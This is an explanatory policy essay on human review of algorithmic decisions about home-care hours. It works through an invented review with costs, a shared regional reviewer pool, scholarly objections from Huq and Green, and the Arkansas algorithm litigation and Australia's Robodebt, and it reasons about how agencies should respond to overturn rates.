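A reviewer might use a second AI model to look for faults in the first one's recommendation. Research suggests that this makes people less likely to defer to the AI, but not always more accurate. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments in which people made decisions with an AI recommendation. When a second opinion always appeared beside it, they followed wrong recommendations less often but also rejected more of the right ones. This happened whether the opinion came from a person or another model. People who could choose when to ask a peer for an opinion sometimes followed fewer wrong recommendations without rejecting more of the right ones.

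Reviewers may judge better after hearing both sides than after hearing only an objection. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 after either a debate between two AI systems or a consultation with one. Accuracy was about ten points higher after the debates. But those claims could be checked against published evidence, while the facts that decide a care review may not be recorded anywhere.

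A second model may also make the same mistakes as the first. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared many models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A language model is unlikely to err in the same ways as a points table, but it can use the same inputs. If software put a false sentence in the assessor's notes, the second model will read it too and may cite it with confidence, which would give the reviewer two sources to defer to instead of one.

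It is safer to have the model search the care worker's log for every entry about mornings and link each one to the original page. The reviewer can check 14 entries in a couple of minutes, but she can't easily check a summary that says the woman "mostly manages". If the agency also wants arguments, it should ask the model for the best case for 18 hours and the best case for 28, with links and no conclusion. It should show them to the reviewer only after she has written down her own figure. She still has to open the links, because a cited source can make a wrong answer more persuasive, as seemed to happen in the trial by Chanda and colleagues.

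The agency can test such an aid directly by planting errors in test files. It can give its reviewers the same kind of files with and without the aid, and drop the aid if reviewers using it catch no more errors or wrongly overturn correct results more often.

### One review from start to finish

Suppose the agency in the invented case has nine office staff, two of them nurses, and makes 400 care decisions a year. R. Patel, one of the nurses, approved the 18 hours. The other nurse shares an office with her, so the agency borrows M. Osei, a nurse from a neighbouring agency, and lends one of its own in return. A written agreement lets Osei set the hours without anyone's approval.

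| Date | Who | Step | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March | Coordinator | Takes the woman's call, protects her 28 hours and books Osei | 10 |
| 18 March | Coordinator | Collects both years' answers, the notes and the log; seals the recommendation and Patel's approval | 25 |
| 20 March | Osei | Reads the open part of the file | 25 |
| 20 March | Osei | Phones the woman, then the care worker | 30 |
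| 25 March | Osei | Visits (30 minutes of this is travel) and writes down the hours she would give for each activity | 80 |
| 27 March | Osei | Opens the recommendation and settles each difference | 10 |
| 27 March | Osei | Completes the review record | 15 |
| 27 March | Coordinator | Phones the woman with the result and posts the notice | 10 |
| 30 March | Manager | Changes the rota for 6 April | 15 |

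After the visit, Osei writes down seven hours each for getting in and out of bed, for washing and dressing, and for meals. She adds five for housework, two for shopping and 1¾ for a short visit each evening, for a total of 29¾ hours. She then opens the sealed recommendation, which is 11¾ hours lower, and has to explain each hour of the difference.

Osei's review record shows that she corrects the answer about getting out of bed and overrides the software on night-time care. She lowers her own figure for housework from five hours to the software's two, because the new allowance applies to everyone and she saw nothing in the woman's home that called for an exception. The result is 26¾ hours. If the woman had got up easily during the visit, and the care worker had said she now did so every day, Osei would have agreed with the software about the bed and written down why.

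The review takes 3 hours 40 minutes, including 2 hours 40 minutes of Osei's time. Having another nurse re-examine one case in ten adds an average of 16 minutes per review, and planting one test file for every 20 real cases adds eight. The advocate's later calls about retaliation take another 45 minutes, bringing the total to about 4 hours 50 minutes. At an invented rate of $60 an hour, the review costs about $290, slightly less than one week of the ten disputed hours of care would cost.

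If Osei has only an hour, she should spend ten minutes on the log, ten on the phone with the woman, twenty with the care worker, ten on the recommendation and ten on the record. She would probably still find the error about the bed, but she could easily miss the danger at night unless she asked about falls. She should note that she did not visit, so that the woman can ask for a visit if she disagrees with the result.

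The weak point in this procedure is that Osei and the agency's nurse review each other's decisions. If Osei often overturns the agency's decisions, its nurse may start to overturn hers in return, or the two may tacitly agree not to overturn each other's. Both are less likely when more agencies take part.

### A regional pool of reviewers

A small care home can't hire its own independent reviewer, but 12 homes can share one. If each home is like the one in the section on retaliation, with 24 residents and one nurse on each shift, it receives about one request for review a quarter. An outside body also reviews two randomly chosen residents a month to hide who requested one. That makes 28 reviews a year for each home and 336 for all 12.

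The reviews take 1,176 hours, at three hours each plus half an hour's travel. Re-examining one in ten and reviewing ten planted files brings the total to about 1,325 hours, just under one full-time post. The pool should split the post between two people, so that they can check each other's cases and cover each other's holidays. It could also swap some of the re-examined cases with another region, because two colleagues soon come to think alike.

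Suppose the post costs $110,000 a year with overheads, a part-time administrator $22,000, and travel and insurance $12,000. Each home would pay $12,000 a year, or $500 a resident, which is about $1.40 a day. Most of that pays for the random reviews, which keep requests confidential. If the pool handled only requests, the cost would drop to roughly $1,700 a home, but the manager would know that every visit followed a complaint. With one random review a month at each home instead of two, each home would pay about $7,000 a year, and one review in four would come from a request.

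If homes paid for each review, they could save money by discouraging residents from requesting one. A fixed charge per bed avoids this. A regulator or a joint board that includes residents' representatives should hold the reviewer's contract, for several years at a time, so that no home can choose its reviewer or drop her after she overturns a decision. Otherwise the reviewer would depend on the managers she checks, and her incentive to please them could be as strong as a WISeR company's incentive to refuse.

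The homes must also agree in advance to carry out the reviewer's decisions. A manager may reasonably worry about who is liable if the reviewer lifts a night-time restriction and the resident then falls. The pool's insurance should cover that decision, and the manager should be able to ask the other reviewer for a second opinion within a day. The pool also needs someone on call for restrictions that start the same night, because a visit the following week would be too late for a resident whom staff won't let walk to the toilet.

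## What reviewing single cases can and cannot correct

M. Osei's review gives the woman in the invented case 8¾ hours a week more than the software recommended. It doesn't help a neighbour who, like her, is alone at night and has fallen, because the software still has no question about nights. It also doesn't restore the housework hours that the agency cut for everyone. How much this weakens the case for a right to review depends on the right's purpose.

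### Reasons for the right

The most obvious reason for human review is that it corrects mistakes. An agency can test whether it does by planting errors in the files its reviewers check.

Another reason is that someone who stands to lose care should be heard. This is partly testable too. Abiri cites research by Tom Tyler, who found that people accept even unwelcome decisions more readily when the authority explains itself clearly and treats them with respect. But many supporters would want a hearing even if it made nobody more accepting, because they think it is wrong to cut an old woman's care without listening to her, and no experiment could settle that moral question.

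Review also makes somebody answerable. After Arkansas let an algorithm decide how many hours of care people received, nurses told them that the computer had cut their hours, according to Kevin De Liban, a lawyer for some of those affected. A named reviewer who has the power to change the result cannot blame the computer. It is easy to check whether she has that power, but who deserves the blame for a bad result is partly a moral question.

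### Huq's alternative: a well-calibrated machine

The legal scholar Aziz Huq examined the usual justifications for a right to a human decision and found each inadequate, according to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*. He would instead give people a right to a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. For machine decisions, this means a right to a well-calibrated decision. A care tool would be well calibrated if the people it gave 18 hours needed 18 hours on average, and the same held for every other result.

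Huq also warns that appeals can add errors. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, he imagines wealthy parents objecting to low grades that their children deserved, and human reviewers wrongly raising some of those grades. He therefore wants review to cover how the tool performs overall and how it could improve.

The warning is sound, but how far it applies to care depends on who appeals and how well reviewers perform. An agency can measure both. In the earlier example, the reviewer worsened a good tool's results when she checked every recommendation, but she reduced errors when she saw only contested decisions.

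A well-calibrated tool can also be badly wrong about individuals. Suppose it gives two women 18 hours of care each, but one needs 10 and the other needs 26. The tool is perfectly calibrated because they need 18 on average, yet it is wrong by eight hours for each of them. A check of averages won't show that the second woman gets too few hours, but a reviewer who visits her can find this out. Such mistakes may happen because, as Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue, automated decisions often rely too much on quantifiable data and leave out the rest. They also concede that humans often review algorithms' output badly. The second woman therefore needs a sound tool, a right to review and a reviewer who has time to visit.

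### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, doubts that people can oversee algorithms as the rules expect. He argues that the rules make faulty systems look legitimate and let agencies shift the blame for failures onto the staff who were supposed to catch them. He would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm, and to produce evidence that its human oversight works, before adopting it.

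R. Patel, the nurse who approved the 18 hours, is in this position. She is the obvious person to blame, although she did not write the rules.

The objection applies less to review on request than to sign-off. Osei sees only contested cases, and she has the time and authority to change the decisions. If the agency publishes its overturn rate, each decision she changes is also evidence against the tool, so her work may weaken a faulty system's legitimacy. But Green is right about an agency that launches an untested tool on the grounds that anyone it harms can appeal. Researchers could find out how often this happens by comparing how thoroughly agencies test their tools where people have a right to review and where they don't. An agency can also divide responsibility, so that Osei answers for her review and the director for the rules.

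### How Arkansas replaced its nurses' judgement

Until 2013, a state nurse visited each applicant for home care in Arkansas, asked about 30 questions and decided how many hours of care the person would get. The state then introduced a questionnaire of more than 280 questions, but the nurse still decided the hours. From January 2016, the nurse asked the same questions and an algorithm set the hours, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas. The algorithm sorted people into 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. The state's human services department had chosen the hours for each group itself, and later admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind them.

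The department defended the algorithm as more objective than nurses, whose decisions it considered open to favouritism. Some people gained hours, but a departmental review in May 2016 found that 47% of recipients, about 4,000 people, had lost hours. The department produced no figures on how much anyone had gained or lost.

Bradley Ledgerwood, who had cerebral palsy, relied on his parents for care. The state cut the care it paid for from 56 hours a week to 32, although his condition had not changed (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, 2020, *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*). Ethel Jacobs, who was 90 and bedridden, with advanced dementia and a feeding tube, went from 46 hours to 35.

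Jacobs sued in federal court. During the 2016 trial, De Liban asked Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who had invented the algorithm, to sort a client's answers himself. Fries did this for Jacobs and found that the software had put her in a less severe category than it should have (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts*, 2016), an error nobody in the department had noticed.

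The litigation revealed that the software supplier had used a version of the algorithm that ignored diabetes and had coded cerebral palsy wrongly. The Markup (2020) reports that these faults reduced the hours of hundreds of people. The supplier accepted responsibility for the coding mistake. Fries later told the state that leaving out diabetes had disadvantaged about 19% of recipients, though he considered the choice of version a marginal decision rather than an error.

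When officials discussed the cerebral palsy fault by email, some suggested that people who had not appealed had given up their right to contest the cuts. One official eventually argued for compensating them. De Liban asked how anyone could have appealed over a software fault that the department itself had not found.

### What a hearing could find

Recipients had a right to a hearing throughout. According to De Liban, by one point before the federal ruling, 196 people had appealed and only nine had won, mostly on procedural grounds. If those who appealed were typical of the programme, about 37 of them had lost hours because the software ignored diabetes, about four times the number who won for any reason.

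Hearings could reveal some of the faults in Arkansas but not others:

| Fault | Could a single hearing reveal it? |
|---|---|
| The nurse recorded an answer wrongly | Yes, through witnesses or a doctor's statement |
| The notice did not explain the cut | Yes, and the recipient could ask the official to dismiss the cut |
| The software put someone in the wrong group | Only if an expert sorted the answers by hand |
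| The software ignored diabetes or miscoded cerebral palsy | Very unlikely without the code, the original design or many similar cases |
| The department had lost the data behind each group's hours | Probably not, because the official took those hours as given |
| The department had not properly announced the new rule | No, this was a question for a court |

### The rulings and what came after

In the federal case, Judge D. Price Marshall ordered the department to restore Jacobs's hours until it explained the specific reasons for changing them. His ruling covered only her. The department promised to correct its notices for everyone but kept the algorithm.

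In January 2017, seven recipients sued in a state court. They argued that the department had not told the public what its new rule would change, namely that an algorithm would replace the nurses' judgement. Judge Wendell Griffen temporarily stopped the department from cutting their hours, but his order protected only the seven, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services. The state Supreme Court upheld it that November. It also held that the seven did not have to use the department's own appeals first, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). This was important because a hearing official could not have struck down the rule. (The plaintiffs alleged an average cut of 43%. Brown and colleagues give this as the effect of the algorithm in general, but it describes only people who had reason to sue.)

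On 14 May 2018, Griffen barred the department from using the algorithm for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly. The programme then served about 8,800 people, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018). Getting an order that covered them all had taken almost two and a half years from the first cuts.

The department issued an emergency rule that same week so that it could keep using the algorithm. Griffen suspended the rule and found the department in contempt, the Associated Press (2018) reported. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* quotes an email in which an official told the state's Medicaid director that going back to nurses' discretion was not an option. The state Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding by five votes to two in April 2019, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. By then the algorithm was no longer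 in use. The department had proposed an amended version through the normal procedure, but the public objected and the legislature forced it to abandon the proposal, as Brown and colleagues describe.

The replacement caused different problems. It found 30% of people in the programme ineligible for any care, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by lawyers who fought both systems. Three people appealed immediately and asked to keep their care, but the department stopped or reduced it, and they went without help for several months. They could not recover money from the state, so they sued individual officials.

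In 2023 the department agreed to pay $460,000, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023). It also agreed to continue care automatically for anyone who appeals in time, unless they decline, and to report how many people appeal. The money went only to the three plaintiffs and their lawyers' organisation, but the other two promises also help recipients who never sued.

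### Robodebt and the jobseeker penalties

Australia's Robodebt scheme continued even though a tribunal repeatedly found it unlawful. The scheme was meant to find overpaid benefits by averaging people's income. Suppose a man earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other half. His average was $500 a fortnight, so the calculation treated him as having earned $500 in every fortnight he was out of work. The scheme raised 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people, according to *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026).

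Only about 400 debts, roughly one in 2,000, reached the tribunal. It ruled against the scheme in around 210 cases, and the government appealed none of them. The tribunal held its first-level hearings in private and did not publish its reasons. An appeal would have brought a public hearing and perhaps a ruling that the government had to apply to everyone. Each person who won escaped a debt, but the scheme kept raising others, at up to 20,000 a week. It lasted more than three years, until a Federal Court case in 2019.

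The tribunal's successor may publish key rulings and refer a recurring fault to the department, the minister or an advisory council. The department should report within three months on what it has done, but Carney points out that nothing guarantees a remedy. The council declined to investigate the first fault referred to it, although the department had already paused the affected debts.

Individual review does not seem to have found the fault in the jobseeker penalties. Between April 2022 and July 2024, software cancelled jobseekers' payments without the oversight that the law required, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025). Carney notes that the tribunal neither detected the problem nor referred it. A jobseeker could argue that he had met his obligations, but he was unlikely to know that the software had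 not been updated when the law changed. In December 2024, the responsible department told the Ombudsman of a possible problem. The Ombudsman's seven recommendations included finding and correcting automation errors quickly when they could affect many people.

### From one overturned decision to the rest

These cases support critics who object that individual remedies leave a systematic fault in place. Quiet corrections can also help hide the fault. KFF Health News reported that lawyers in Florida could often get someone's Medicaid cover restored by contacting the state agency's general counsel directly, but most residents did not know about this route. Upturn's *Calculated Need*, a report on home care algorithms in five US jurisdictions, calls such tools political choices and urges advocates to see challenges to them as part of a bigger fight for a different system of care.

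But systematic faults often come to light through a single case. If Jacobs had not sued, Fries would not have sorted her answers in court. She also needed her hours back at once and could not wait years for the legislature. Arkansas had no duty to look for other people with the same problem once one person had won.

An agency could adopt a simple rule. Whenever a reviewer overturns a decision, she records the cause, and the agency searches for others whom it may have affected, whether or not they have asked for a review. Different causes call for different searches:

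| Cause | Whose cases to search |
|---|---|
| An assessor recorded an answer wrongly | The same assessor's other recent cases |
| The rules leave out a need | Everyone likely to have that need |
| The software does not follow its own rules | Everyone with the affected answer or diagnosis |
| The notice gave no usable reason | Everyone who received the same wording |

If the rules leave out a need, the agency may have no data on it. After Osei's review, the agency cannot search the software's records for people who are unsafe at night, because the software never recorded that. But it can list people who live alone and have fallen, and phone them. Calling 50 people for 20 minutes each would take about 17 hours. The search should never reduce anyone's care, or people would come to fear their neighbours' appeals.

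The agency also needs a threshold for suspending the tool. One confirmed coding fault should be enough to stop cuts in the affected cases. For a suspected gap in the rules, the threshold should include a minimum number of reviews as well as an overturn rate. If reviewers normally overturn 30% of contested decisions, about one in six groups of five reviews will have three or more overturned by chance.

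Suspending a tool can be expensive. According to Carney, Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, was found to treat people with irregular pay dates unfairly, but the government refused to rebuild it because it thought the cost too high. Stopping only the affected part of a tool costs less, and an agency can plan for it before launch. The simplest plan is to let existing recipients keep their hours of care while a nurse decides for new applicants. Arkansas had no such plan that its officials would accept.

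Outside auditors can find faults that no appeal raises. Before the launch in Arkansas, an auditor could have made up 50 clients, some with diabetes or cerebral palsy, sorted them by hand and compared the results with the software's. That would probably have exposed both faults within days. The law professor Jennifer Oliva wants regulators to require safety checks before insurers use software to decide on cover, according to The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care*.

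If an agency refuses to search, the people affected can sue as a group, or challenge the rule itself, as the seven in Arkansas did. A court can then protect people who never complained. But Brown and colleagues warn that court relief almost always comes late and is sometimes temporary, because an agency may correct its procedure and keep the tool.

A victory in one state does not bind another either. In 2025 Nebraska introduced a tool from interRAI, the research network behind the Arkansas algorithm. *Benefits slashed*, in the Flatwater Free Press, reports that the new tool cut funding levels for nearly 600 people with disabilities, although 717 more people have gained access to services since then. In May 2026 the National Health Law Program announced that Legal Aid of Nebraska and three other organisations had challenged the new system in court.

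### If reviewers overturn 12 decisions out of 20

Suppose a care agency's tool has set care hours for 400 people with Parkinson's disease. Twenty asked for a review, and reviewers raised the hours for 12 of them.

If the reviewers were right, at least 12 of the 400 results (3%) were wrong. People who ask for a review are not typical, so the 60% overturn rate does not imply 240 errors among all 400 results.

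Even so, 12 out of 20 is unusually high. If reviewers normally overturn 30% of contested decisions and Parkinson's cases were no different, they would overturn 12 or more out of 20 only about once in 200 times. But an agency that tracks 40 diagnoses, each with 20 reviews, has nearly a one in five chance of seeing at least one such result by luck. This result for Parkinson's is enough reason to investigate and pause cuts, but it does not prove that the tool is faulty.

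The reviewers' reasons are more informative. Suppose nine of the 12 records describe someone who moved well during the assessor's visit but could not get out of a chair later, when the medicine had worn off. This is common in Parkinson's, and the tool's questions cover only what the person could do during the visit. Nine similar records suggest a gap in the rules, while 12 unrelated mistakes would suggest careless assessors or bad luck.

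The agency should immediately stop using the tool to cut the hours of people with Parkinson's. If 30 people were due to lose an average of six hours a week, at $30 an hour, a four-week pause would cost $21,600. If a quarter of those cuts were wrong, the pause would keep seven or eight people from losing help they need.

During the pause, the agency should pick 40 people at random from the 380 who did not ask, and have reviewers assess them without seeing the tool's results. At three hours each, this takes two reviewers two weeks. Suppose they find that 10 of the 40 have too few hours. That rate, 25%, is far below the 60% among people who asked, but it suggests about 95 of the 380 are getting too little care. With a sample this small, the true number could plausibly be from about 50 to 155.

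The agency should then add a question about the worst part of the day, put it to the remaining 340 people and recalculate their hours. Anyone who lost hours because of the missing question should get them back, along with a refund for any help they paid for in the meantime. The agency should explain the mistake to them in writing, since most will not know about it.

If the sample had included only one person with too few hours, the agency could resume most of the cuts. It should still add the question, because nine people have already shown that the tool can miss what happens when the medicine wears off.
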